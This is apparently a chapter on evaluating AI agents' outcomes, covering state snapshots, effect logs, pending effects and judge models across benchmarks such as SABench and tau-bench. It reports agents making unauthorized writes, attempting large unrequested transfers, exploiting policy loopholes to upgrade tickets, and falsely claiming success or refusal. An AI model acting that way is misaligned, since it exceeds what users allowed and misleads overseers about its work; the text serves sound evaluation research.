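The closed-world rule catches damage that nobody foresaw, but it also rejects acceptable by-products. A list of prohibitions allows those by-products, along with any damage missing from the list. A good argument for starting with the closed-world rule is that its mistakes are easier to notice. If it fails a good run, the unexplained change appears in the report, and the author can look at it and add a permission. If a list of prohibitions doesn't cover a deleted invoice, the run passes and nobody has a reason to inspect it.

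The argument is strongest for databases, where the sandbox's designer knows every table and an ordinary action changes only a few records. On a desktop computer, opening one program may write caches, thumbnails and lists of recent files, and a task author could spend more time listing permitted changes than writing the task. *LegacyWorld* therefore monitors only selected files, database rows and application settings. An unexpected change to any of these makes the run invalid, but the checker does not detect changes elsewhere. The monitored area should therefore include every place where a change could matter to a declared observer.

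An author can find most harmless by-products in advance by doing the task correctly in several ways, such as through the browser and through the programming interface, and listing every unexplained change. Someone has to decide whether to permit each one, because a correct solution can still leave behind something the office wouldn't want. Later runs will produce other unexplained changes. A checker can mark those runs "needs review" instead of failing them. Once somebody has classified the change, the author can add it to the permitted or forbidden list and rescore the stored runs.

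Prohibitions are still useful under the closed-world rule because they record how serious a change is. Without them, state C and the stray log file get the same verdict. If the author has forbidden deleting any invoice the task didn't ask the agent to move, the report can list state C first and leave the log file for later.

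## Effects that a snapshot of the final state does not show

A state difference lists only the changes that are still present when the checker takes its snapshot. Suppose an agent files the three invoices and records the total correctly, then emails the invoices to someone outside the office and permanently deletes the copy in the Sent folder. The final state, E, holds the same files, records and messages as state A. The canonical forms match, the state difference contains only required changes, and an office worker who opens every folder will find nothing wrong. Every rule described so far treats E as the same outcome as A, even though someone outside the office now has the invoices.

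An effect can be missing from a snapshot because it left the environment, because the agent undid it, or because it hasn't happened yet.

| Effect | Example | Why the snapshot doesn't show it |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | The agent emails the invoices to an outsider | The outsider's mailbox isn't part of the environment |
| Undone | The agent puts the invoices in a public folder for an hour, then removes them | The folder is empty again |
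| Pending | The agent asks an outside service to pay acme, and the service hasn't done it yet | Nothing has changed so far |

Before the run ended in state E, the email left the environment and the agent then removed the only local trace of it. A larger snapshot could reveal the email if the sandbox simulated the outsider's mailbox, but it wouldn't show that the invoices had been in a public folder.

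### Adding an effect log

The usual remedy is an effect log, a list of events that the sandbox records as they happen and the agent can't edit. The checker can treat this log as one more table in the final state, so the earlier definitions still apply. In state E, the log has a row for the email, with its recipient and attachments. The task neither required nor permitted that row, so the run fails under the closed-world rule.

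Log entries need a canonical form too, but that form must keep repeated entries, because paying an invoice twice is a different outcome from paying it once.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) uses such a log to study what agents do when a request seems to fail. For each required effect, Li counts how many times it happened during the run (x) and how many of those still stand at the end (ℓ). If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, then x = 2 and ℓ = 1. The customer's final balance is correct, so a checker that tests only the balance would pass the run. Li counts it as a duplicate because "a refunded double charge was still charged". The agents reported that they had completed the task in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so their closing messages wouldn't reliably have revealed the problem either.

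### What belongs in the log

If every action were logged, the comparison would again be between paths rather than outcomes, and correct runs would count as different because of their steps. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) suggests that this could affect many good runs. It found at least one breach of procedure in 48 of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had perfect scores on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. One frequent breach was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the rules forbid but which doesn't necessarily change anything for the customer.

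An event belongs in the log if it reached someone outside the environment, if nobody can reverse it, or if the agent needed permission for it. These tests overlap, but each can cover events that the others miss. *Cordon* (2026), which describes a system for controlling agents' actions, separates local changes that the system can roll back from effects that others can see, such as messages and network requests. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an effect irreversible if the system running the agent can't restore the earlier situation by itself. A sent email reaches someone outside the environment and can't be reversed. Briefly giving all staff access to a payroll folder may be reversible and reach nobody outside the environment, but the agent would still have needed permission.

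| Event | Log it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An email to a supplier | Yes | The agent can't recall it |
| A payment, later refunded | Yes | Money left the account |
| The 2025 invoice deleted, then restored | Yes | The agent had no permission to delete it |
| An invoice opened and read | No | This is part of the route |
| A payment request that the bank rejected | No | No payment took place |
| A repeated request that the service recognized as a repeat | No | The service acted only once |

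Some reads disclose information. If an agent pastes a supplier's bank details into an outside search engine, it sends them outside the organization, even though the tool may be labelled read-only. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) therefore treats such a call as an effect when nobody can undo the disclosure.

Failed calls leave no effect, but they can still be alarming. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, found that three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 in a simulated bank and failed only because the balance was too low. A tester would want to know about these attempts, but they belong in a separate report on the agent's conduct, because the outcome for the account holder was the same as if the agent had never tried.

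A retry is harmless when the service can recognize it. Many services accept an idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to a request so that the service carries it out only once, even if it arrives several times. In Li's experiments, agents repeated 432 delayed requests with the original key, and none caused a duplicate. When the first request had no key, 68% of 56 repeats caused duplicates. The log should therefore record the actions the service carried out rather than the number of requests the agent sent.

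Skipped checks are harder to classify. *PolicyGuide* (2026) examined how often agents in passing customer-service runs made changes without first looking up the information that company policy required. With a standard agent design, at least one required lookup was missing before 25.4% of the changes on airline tasks and 47.6% on retail tasks. An agent that cancels a booking without checking the fare rules may happen to be right, and the customer then gets the same result as from a careful agent. The company should still care, because an agent that skips the check will eventually make a wrong change. But adding lookups to the effect log would split one outcome into several, so it is better to check them separately as part of procedure.

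A log can also contain too little. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested a check that uses only two facts, whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one. Human reviewers labelled 120 of the 2,160 runs and found 11 in which the agent made a forbidden change. The check caught all 11, while a language model judging the transcripts passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the setup. But the check ignores what the agent changed, and it marked as failures only 24 of the 53 runs in which the reviewers disagreed with the agent's decision to make or withhold a change. The benchmark's own scoring, based mainly on the final database, marked 40 of them as failures. An effect log should therefore supplement the comparison of final states.

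### Unauthorized writes in SABench

SABench, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, uses a log of writes for 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has an authorization set, which lists the writes that the user's request allows. It specifies which object and fields the agent may change and whether it may notify anyone.

The checker works in four steps:

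1. It extracts every successful write from the record of tool calls. It ignores reads, failed calls and repeats that have no further effect.
2. It puts each write in a standard form: the tool, the action, the object, the fields changed, and whether the write reached anyone outside the workspace.
3. It replays the writes in order on a copy of the starting state and checks whether the result meets the task's goal.
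4. It removes the authorized writes from the list. Anything left over is a violation.

With W for the set of successful writes, Aₑ for the authorization set and Aᵢ for a small allowance for bookkeeping, the violations are

W \ (Aₑ ∪ Aᵢ).

The allowance covers only marking a message as read when the agent also does something else with it, such as replying.

In one task, a client has emailed a complaint about a technical fault, and the user asks the agent to respond. The authorization set contains one write, a reply to that email. A support ticket about the same complaint is also open, and four of the eleven models added a comment to it. Their runs met the goal but contained an unauthorized write. Applied to state E, the same method would find two unauthorized writes: the email to the outsider and the deletion of the sent copy.

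Because the formula compares sets, it would miss a second identical reply to the client. Li's counts would catch it.

Each of the 11 models tried each task once, which gave 2,211 runs.

| Runs | Share with an unauthorized write |
|---|---|
| All runs | 15.2% |
| Runs that met the goal | 12.8% |
| Runs that met the goal, unambiguous tasks only | 4.1% |

The difference between the last two rows comes from 45 tasks with ambiguous requests. For example, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The agent should ask which one the user means, so the authorization set is empty. The list of goals is empty too, so every run counts as meeting the goal. Of the 252 runs that met the goal with an unauthorized write, 192 were on these tasks. The other 60 were among the 1,477 successful runs on unambiguous tasks, which gives the 4.1% rate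 (95% interval 2.2% to 6.4%). This rate is the better measure of how often an agent meets the goal but also makes an unauthorized write.

The models differed far more in how often they committed violations than in how often they succeeded. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each met the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized writes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Newer models exist, and their rates may differ.

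None of these figures measures how often a snapshot would miss a violation. An extra comment on a ticket, for example, is still there at the end of the run, so a complete state difference would show it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* does not separate such violations from those that leave no trace in the final state.

On the ambiguous tasks, SABench counts any write before a clarifying question as a violation, and agents broke this rule in 38.8% of runs. The rule is easy to apply because the checker doesn't have to interpret what the agent wrote. It is also fair in one respect, since the agents were instructed to ask instead of guessing. The order matters because an agent that forwards the wrong email can't get it back by asking afterwards.

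But the list of writes includes saving a draft and marking a message as read. An agent that drafts a forwarding message for each of Alice's emails and then asks which to send would fail SABench, even though it hasn't committed the user to anything and many users would find the drafts helpful. The effect log described above would omit the drafts unless the user had forbidden them.

This strictness probably doesn't explain most of the 38.8%. Counting only writes that people outside the workspace could see still gave a rate of 27.3% on ambiguous tasks, compared with 2.0% on the others. Separately, forgiving every case of marking a message as read, along with some ticket updates, removed only 12 of 421 unauthorized writes. A bigger doubt is whether the requests were ambiguous at all. Human annotators reached a clear majority on 13 of the tasks that SABench labels ambiguous, and on 10 of those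 they agreed that the agent needed to ask.

People also disagree about what a request authorizes. Three annotators judged 106 writes without seeing SABench's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78, and the majority verdict matched SABench's on 72 of those. The other 28 had no clear majority, so anyone who writes an authorization set will have to decide some cases on which reasonable people disagree.

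### Effects that are still pending

An effect log records what has happened, so it also lacks pending effects. Suppose the office also wants an outside service to send acme a receipt. The agent requests the receipt, the service replies that it has accepted the request, and the run ends. If the checker looks for the receipt immediately, it finds none and fails the run, even though the service sends the receipt a minute later.

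Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) isolated this problem in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* by replaying a fixed series of tool calls, with no model involved. The calls asked a local service to write a value, which it did after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. They ran 50 trials at each delay under three scoring policies.

| When the checker scored the run | Successes with no delay | Successes with a delay |
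|---|---|---|
| As soon as the run ended | 50 of 50 | 0 of 150 |
| After the write had finished | 50 of 50 | 150 of 150 |
| After cancelling any pending write and confirming the cancellation | 50 of 50 | 0 of 150 |

Immediate scoring differed from the eventual result in all 150 trials with a delay and in none of the 50 without one. The agent's actions were identical in every trial, but its success rate was 25% or 100% depending on when the checker ran. Immediate scoring and cancellation produced the same number of successes, but only cancellation made the failures final.

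Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays themselves, so the 150 disagreements show how the error arises but not how often it occurs in real evaluations. The repeated trials confirmed only that the timing was stable.

Their rule is to call a run a success or a failure only when no remaining effect can change that verdict. For the receipt, this leaves the tester with several choices:

- Wait until the service reports that it has sent the receipt or failed to.
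- Cancel the request and get confirmation that the service can no longer send it. A request to cancel isn't enough.
- Give a verdict at once if every possible result leads to the same one. If the agent recorded a total of 200.00, the run fails whether or not the receipt goes out.
- Report the run as unresolved.

Waiting for a pending effect to happen is the natural choice in a sandbox, where the tester can often move the clock forward. Outside a sandbox, waiting may allow real harm, such as a payment to the wrong supplier. Cancelling the effect prevents the harm but can turn a run that would have succeeded into a failure.

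The task should also state the period it covers. "The agent requested the receipt", "the receipt went out within 24 hours" and "the receipt went out eventually" are different outcomes, and a run can achieve one without the others.

Waiting and looking again works only if the tester knows how long an effect can take. Li proves the equivalent result for agents. Suppose a request times out, and the service can't recognize a repeat. Either the request was lost, or it is still on its way and will take effect in an hour. Until then, everything the agent can read is the same in both cases. If the request was lost, the agent has to send it again to finish the task, perhaps after ten minutes. Because it can't tell the two cases apart, it will also resend the request when the original is still on its way, and the effect will happen twice.

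In Li's simulations, recent frontier models produced duplicates in 56% of runs when the original request was still on its way, but in only 0.5% when the write had already taken effect. Li introduced these faults deliberately, so these aren't real-world rates. Software that made the agent wait two minutes before checking prevented duplicates in 99% of runs when the request was always delayed by 90 seconds. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, a one-hour wait prevented them in only 84%.

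A checker that keeps rereading the final state has the same problem, so it should query the service to find out what happened to the request. Casheekar and Tangirala propose an open-effects record for this. Each entry lists the action that started the effect, the system responsible, an identifier such as a job number, the current status, and the states the effect could still reach. For the receipt, the status stays "pending" after the service accepts the request and changes only when the service reports the result. An empty record doesn't prove that nothing is pending, because the software that fills it may have missed an effect.

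Pending effects can also spoil a comparison between runs. In a second test, Casheekar and Tangirala started another run on the same service while the first run's write was still pending. The late write changed the value scored in the second run in 150 of 200 pairs, which were again all the pairs with a delay. This never happened when each run had its own storage, or when the tester waited for the write to finish and then reset the service. A source run and a follow-up run need one of these protections, or the follow-up may appear to fail because of something the source run did.

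Published benchmarks often leave unclear how they handle unfinished work. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documentation of ten benchmarks and found no explanation for six, including the computer-use benchmark OSWorld, and partial information for two. The question didn't arise for the other two, one of them τ-bench, because their tools finish every change before returning a result. One person reviewed the ten selected benchmarks, so the results don't show how common the omission is elsewhere.

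### Refusing and doing nothing

A snapshot can miss the very effect that the task required. In some τ-bench tasks, a customer asks for something that the company's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that does nothing also passes these tasks. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

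An agent that does nothing passes a smaller share of the retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues put that share at 6%, and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found 5 of 115, or about 4%. The airline tasks may still have this weakness. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 release of τ²-bench still scores them by the final database and any information that the agent had to give the customer. If a task requires no change to the database and no particular information, an agent that does nothing passes both checks.

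A log of only database writes can't distinguish the two cases, because it is empty in both. Im's check, for example, labels every run without a write a "correct refusal" if the task called for no writes. The log also has to include the agent's reply to the customer.

| What the agent did | Final database | Writes | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the ticket and explained why it couldn't change it | Unchanged | None | A refusal |
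| Nothing | Unchanged | None | None |
| Changed the ticket, changed it back, then refused | Unchanged | Two | A refusal |

The checker reads the agent's reply to check what the customer was told, which is part of the outcome. It doesn't use the reply as evidence about the database, so it doesn't matter here that agents' closing messages have been unreliable reports of their own work.

Liu and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence. Their benchmark checks the tool calls for critical actions and uses a language model to judge whether the final reply refuses or asks for clarification. On tasks where the agent should have held back, this was the result across 17 models:

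| Result | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent held back and said so | 59.9% |
| The agent held back but neither refused nor asked a question | 17.8% |
| The agent went ahead | 19.7% |
| The agent went ahead and then claimed to have refused | 2.6% |

About half of the tasks asked only for information, so going ahead didn't always change anything. On the tasks that did involve a change, a check of the database alone would have counted the first two rows as the same outcome.

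Even if the grader reads the reply, an agent could pass the tasks in which it should not act by politely refusing every request without looking anything up. Liu and colleagues therefore pair each of these tasks with a near-identical one in which the agent should act, and give credit only if the agent gets both right. An agent that always refuses scores zero.

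## Allowing for more than one correct outcome

So far, the invoice task has mostly had one target, state A, plus states that differ from it only in harmless details. Now suppose an agent files the invoices correctly but renames them by date, producing final state F. The invoice from acme, dated 14 January, becomes 2026-01-14, birch's becomes 2026-02-03, and cole's becomes 2026-02-20. The contents and the total are right, and the 2025 invoice is still in inbox/. The instruction doesn't mention file names.

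F is a different outcome from A, because anyone who opens the folder will see the new names. Whether it is also acceptable is debatable. Moving a file normally doesn't change its name, so the agent did something nobody requested. But people who look up invoices by date might like the new names, and the instruction doesn't forbid them.

Anthropic describes a similar problem in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If a task asks for a script without specifying where to save it, and the tests check only one location, an agent can fail through no fault of its own. F is harder to defend, because the filing agent could have kept the old names, whereas the Terminal-Bench agent had to choose some location.

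If the office is happy with F, the checker needs an acceptable set that contains both A and F. There are five common ways to specify one.

### Five ways to specify an acceptable set

With a **single goal state**, the task author saves one final state and rewords the instruction until no other outcome would be right. For the invoices, adding "keep the file names" makes F wrong. The comparison takes little compute and catches every unexpected change that the canonical form preserves. But it rejects any good outcome that the instruction doesn't rule out, and if the saved state is wrong, it accepts runs that repeat the author's mistake.

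One option is to list the acceptable goal states, as *EgoUseBench* does with its set of verified goals. A list containing A and F would accept both, but it would reject names such as 14-01-2026 if its author hadn't thought of them. It would also accept any bad state the author listed by mistake. Lists can also grow quickly. If each of three invoices may keep its name or take either date format, there are 3³ = 27 acceptable states, and with ten invoices there are 59,049. If the office wants all the names to follow one style, only three states are acceptable in either case.

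**Conditions on the state.** The author writes rules that every good final state must satisfy:

- Each of the three invoices appears exactly once in archive/2026/, with its original contents and under any name.
- None of them remains in inbox/.
- The file totals.csv has one new line, containing 250.50.
- Nothing else has changed.

These conditions accept F and all 27 states. "Exactly once" matters because two invoices could have the same date, and the second renamed file might then overwrite the first. But because the conditions allow any name, they also accept an archive in which acme's invoice is called birch. Conditions can wrongly reject a run if they are stricter than the instruction. METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI agents, found this fault in its own tasks. According to Anthropic, the instructions gave agents a score to reach, but the checker required a higher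 one, so models that followed the instructions scored worse than models that ignored the stated goal.

In a **behavioural test**, the checker runs something and examines the result. This suits code, because many different programs can do the same job correctly. In SWE-bench Verified, which uses reported faults from real software projects, a solution passes if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. For the invoices, the checker could run the office's year-end program, which reads every file in archive/2026/ and adds up the amounts. A behavioural test misses damage that the program never encounters, and it can reject good work if the test relies on a detail that the instruction left open, as in Terminal-Bench.

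A **judge model** is a language model that answers a question about the result, such as "Does each file name suit the invoice inside?" It can handle names and wording that nobody could list in advance. It can also accept a wrong result, reject a correct one, or apply a preference that nobody stated.

Here is how the five treat some results if the office accepts any name that isn't misleading. In every row, the total is right and the 2025 invoice is unchanged.

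| Files in archive/2026/ | Acceptable? | Only A | A or F | Conditions | Year-end program | Judge, if it answers correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original names (state A) | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Names such as 2026-01-14 (state F) | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Names such as 14-01-2026 | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The names of acme and birch swapped | No | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
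| Original names, but the bank details missing from one invoice | No | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

No column is right in every row, but a checker that requires both that the conditions hold and that the judge approves is right in all five. The conditions check the contents of the invoices, so the judge only has to consider the names.

### τ-bench's single goal and its corrections

τ-bench, released in 2024, was the origin of the single-goal design for customer-service agents. Its designers wrote an instruction for a simulated customer to go with each target database. They then ran agents on the task, looked for ambiguity, and refined the instruction until only one database outcome remained. Each retail task went through more than 40 trial runs.

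Trial runs are a sensible way to find ambiguity, but they reveal only the alternatives that the trial agents choose. If a customer has two credit cards and every trial agent charges the first, nobody will notice that the instruction also allows the second.

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every task by hand and found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. For example, a customer may ask to pay with "the credit card" and have two on file, but the benchmark accepts only one.

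Some of the targets were also wrong. One retail target included exchanging an item for the identical item, although the policy requires a different option. An airline target included a $150 certificate for a delay, although the policy allows this only after a change or cancellation. An agent could pass these tasks only by breaking the policy in the expected way. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such faults limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks.

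Their corrected version, τ-Bench Verified, clarifies the instructions and repairs the targets. For some tasks it also lists alternatives:

| Request | What the corrected task accepts |
|---|---|
| Book a new flight | No checked bags or three free ones |
| Book the second-cheapest flight | Either of two pairs of flights, with no checked bags or two |
| Cancel a retail order | "Ordered by mistake" or "no longer needed" as the reason |

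Other lists contain the same tool calls in different orders. One gives three orders for updating the flights, passenger and bags on a reservation. If all three produce the same database, a checker that compares final states accepts them without a list. A list of final states is therefore shorter than a list of call sequences, and it makes clearer which choices affect the outcome.

The corrections reversed part of the ranking on the airline tasks. These are averages over three runs:

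| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first after the corrections. Because the corrections changed both instructions and targets, the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from accepting more outcomes. But a faulty set of acceptable outcomes can lower some models' scores more than others.

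A leaderboard of agent reliability, Princeton's *Benchmark*, removes faulty tasks instead of repairing them. It lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known problems and bases its main results on the other 26. The reasons that Princeton gives for excluding tasks include:

- incorrect expected values, such as the wrong passenger details
- targets that contradict the policy, such as cancelling a flight that the agent may not cancel
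- ambiguous or incomplete descriptions
- dates in the past, which make the requested action impossible

The best agent's accuracy is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 left after exclusion. Excluding tasks is quicker than correcting them and avoids arguments about how to fix them. But with only 26 tasks, each one counts for almost four percentage points. Exclusion also removes ambiguous tasks that might have been kept with a longer list of goals.

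Sierra, the company that maintains τ-bench, released τ³-bench in March 2026 with many of the fixes from Amazon's audit and several from Anthropic. A τ-bench airline score therefore means little unless the task version is reported with it.

### The upgraded airline ticket

In some of these tasks, people can agree about the final state and still disagree about whether the run should pass. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a case from τ²-bench. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, so the grader counted refusal as the correct outcome. But the policy also lets passengers change cabin and allows flight changes in the higher cabins. The model upgraded the ticket to a higher cabin, with the customer paying the difference, and then changed the flight. It also found a second route, cancelling the reservation and booking a new one, which it reasoned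 was not a modification.

Nobody told the model to look for these routes, but it found them at several stages of its training. The grader rejected them, which lowered the model's score.

On one reading, the model did better than the benchmark's designers expected. The policy's wording permitted each step, and the customer got the new flight. Anthropic says in its guide for developers that the model failed the test as written but "came up with a better solution for the user".

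The other reading is that the model defeated the purpose of the rule. If an agent can always upgrade the ticket first, the ban on changing basic economy flights has little effect. In the system card, Anthropic describes the behaviour as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions, and notes that the model could downgrade the ticket afterwards. The customer would then hold a basic economy ticket for a different flight, which is what the policy was meant to prevent. That is much harder to defend than a case where the customer pays for the higher cabin and keeps it.

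Cuadron and colleagues apparently read the policy the first way. In one of their corrected tasks, they say the policy's rule for basic economy tickets is to upgrade to economy before changing the flight.

Both sides can see the same upgraded ticket, new flight and extra payment, but they disagree about what the airline wanted. A better canonical form or a fuller effect log wouldn't settle this, because the dispute is about the task, not the state. Only someone with authority over the policy can resolve it.

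Anthropic also tried clearer wording, which stated that the policy aimed to prevent any path to a modification, not just direct modification. The model then stopped using the loopholes. This is good evidence that the original wording was part of the problem and that the model would follow the stricter rule if it was explicit. We still can't tell from this which reading of the original text was correct.

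The scores show why the dispute matters:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Anthropic's corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are tied on the original tasks, close to the ceiling that Cuadron and colleagues estimated, but ten points apart on the corrected tasks. The loopholes explain only part of the difference, because Anthropic fixed other faults too. Anthropic advises against using the original airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy.

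Disagreements like this also occur in ordinary web tasks. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 runs that another project's annotators had marked as successful, and judged 8 of them failures under their own guidelines. Their standard was whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assumed such a user would forgive rounding $5.95 to $6 but not an unrequested warranty. Another team could reasonably set a stricter or looser standard.

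Anthropic suggests testing a task by whether two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on a run. An author can show them F, or the upgraded ticket, before using the task. If they disagree, the author should ask the owner of the rule and then put the answer in both the instruction and the checker. If the rule has no owner, as in a fictional airline, the author has to choose a reading and state it. For runs already completed under the old wording, it is fairer to report the score under each reading than to change the rule and fail agents for breaking it.

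### Acceptable outcomes that are still different

Suppose a customer asks for the cheapest flight to San Francisco on Friday, and two flights share the lowest fare of $260. One leaves at 9:00 and the other at 15:00. An agent that books either one has done its job, so both final states belong to the acceptable set. They are still different outcomes, because the customer has to be at the airport at a different time for each flight.

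A tester who only wants to know whether the agent did the job can compare verdicts, and both runs pass. Checking whether the agent makes the same choice each time requires the full outcome classes, which treat the two flights as different outcomes. A coarser abstraction function, g, falls between these two options. It returns the price, date, route, passenger and payment card, but not the flight number or departure time. Under g, the two bookings count as the same outcome, but a booking for the wrong passenger or at a higher price counts as a different one.

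As before, acceptable and unacceptable states must stay in different classes. If the customer has a meeting in San Francisco at noon, the later flight is useless, so g must also return whether the flight arrives in time.

Merging two acceptable outcomes makes sense when no declared observer would act differently on them. Whether to merge the two cancellation reasons in the corrected retail task therefore depends on the observers. The customer probably doesn't care which reason the agent records. But a company that studies why people cancel would get different statistics, so its analyst should keep the reasons separate.

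Choices can also depend on one another. If two colleagues must travel together, the agent may book both on the 9:00 flight or both on the 15:00 flight. A checker that treats the two flights as equivalent before comparing the bookings would also accept one colleague on each flight. It should first check that both colleagues are on the same flight, then treat the two flights as equivalent.

The safest practice is to store the full outcome class for each run and apply the coarser grouping when writing a report. If the stored result contains only "cheapest flight booked", a tester can't later tell which of the two flights the agent booked.

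### ThinkingBox: a goal state and a question about the reply

Some tasks require an agent to tell the customer something as well as change a record, and there are many correct ways to say it. Microsoft's ThinkingBox, released in August 2026 and used for the 507 business cases in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, checks the two parts separately. It compares the final state with a goal state in every case, and 30 cases add yes/no questions about the agent's final reply. Fifteen of those 30 are travel tasks and fifteen are IT-support tasks at a fictional bank.

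Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room, away from the elevators and ice machines. The agent must add this request to the booking, close the support ticket, and tell the guest that the hotel can't guarantee the room. The checker compares the database with the goal state, then uses a judge model to check whether the agent told the guest that the preference is subject to availability. The run passes only if both checks succeed.

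The goal state in this example contains "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines". An agent that recorded "Quiet room, not near the elevators or ice machines" would fail an exact comparison unless the booking tool standardizes the text. If the tool accepts free text, the checker should exclude that field from the exact comparison and have the judge assess it too.

The designers excluded tasks with several defensible resolutions. Their reviewers revised or removed a case if, for example, the policy supported conflicting outcomes. Excluding these tasks makes the verdicts easier to trust, but it means the benchmark can't test how an agent chooses between good solutions. On the 477 tasks without a question about the agent's reply, an agent can also make the right changes, describe them wrongly to the customer, and still pass. *One Success Isn't Reliability* acknowledges this and explains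 that using a judge on every task would make the main score less consistent.

### Exact text or a judge model

Exact matching works well when the task specifies the words, but badly when the agent has to choose the wording. In *AutomationBench*, for example, the agent must add the label "[RESCHEDULED]", which a checker can match exactly. But suppose the agent must tell a guest that a quiet room isn't guaranteed. A checker that searches for "subject to availability" would reject "The hotel will try, but it can't promise a quiet room" and accept "Quiet rooms are subject to availability, but yours is guaranteed", which says the opposite of what the task requires.

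A grader can also reject a correct number because it is rounded differently. In CORE-Bench, a benchmark based on reproducing scientific results, the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". A numerical tolerance fixes this without a judge. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after researchers corrected this and other faults in the benchmark and ran the model in a less restrictive setup.

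A judge model can recognize different wordings of the same statement, and recent studies find that it usually agrees with people when each question is narrow. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents on mobile phones, compared a judge with human annotators on 100 runs and found that they agreed on 95.7% of individual criteria. Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) found 96% agreement between its judge and people on 941 decisions. Two runs of the same judge differed on 3.3% of those decisions, almost as often as the judge differed from people.

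Small errors can add up when a run must satisfy many criteria. A judge that made independent errors on 4% of criteria would get every criterion right in about 66% of runs with ten criteria. The effect on the final verdict can be smaller, because a judge that correctly fails a run on one criterion reaches the right verdict even if it is wrong about another. In *iPrefBench*, agreement on whether the whole task succeeded was 97.0%, slightly higher than on single criteria.

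The remaining errors may also lean in one direction. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), three psychologists and a judge model scored 1,080 items from 0 to 2, and their scores matched exactly on 91.8%. In the most common disagreement, people gave 1 for a partly satisfied criterion and the judge gave 2. A question should therefore specify what counts as partial compliance. For example, "Does the reply tell the guest that the hotel may be unable to provide a quiet room?" is harder to satisfy by accident than "Does the reply mention availability?", which a judge could answer with yes for almost any mention.

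*RECITE* (2026) seems to be only weak evidence against yes/no questions. It compared GPT-4o with experts who judged revised entry requirements for medical studies. Agreement was fair on whether a revision was acceptable (κ = 0.29) and much better on a scale from 0 to 4 (κ = 0.69). The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second gives partial credit for near misses, and the first is very uncertain. The yes/no question was also broad, since each judge had to consider several matters and decide how many faults were too many. Asking whether a reply contains one particular warning leaves much less to decide.

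Rosset and colleagues tested a more detailed approach on agents that use websites. Their judge system, the Universal Verifier, first uses the task to write separate criteria, without seeing the run. It then selects the relevant screenshots for each criterion before giving a verdict. They compared it with two older judges that don't use such criteria, running all three on GPT-5.2. The comparison used two sets of runs, 140 labelled by their own experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators.

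| Judge | Failed runs accepted (first set, second set) | Successful runs rejected (first set, second set) |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% |
| WebJudge | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

The new system accepted far fewer failures, but it still rejected almost a third of the successes. That may be acceptable to someone who must avoid false successes, but it would badly understate how often an agent finds an unusual solution. Part of the improvement comes from how the system handles screenshots, although Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of the gain in agreement to better criteria. On the second set, the system agreed with people about as well as the annotators agreed with one another (κ = 0.58, compared with 0.53 to 0.57).

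They also found that models often add "phantom criteria", requirements that the task never stated. For the invoices, a model might add "keeps the original file names" and so reject state F. A person should therefore review the criteria before scoring any run. Some criteria also need conditions. If the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic, the checker should apply only the criterion that fits what was in stock.

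Judges are less reliable on visual results than on text. In *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a judge ranked 24 text results much as people did (a correlation of 0.79), but its ranking of 24 visual results correlated weakly and negatively with theirs (−0.26). The samples are small, but the difference is large enough to justify checking a judge separately on each kind of output.

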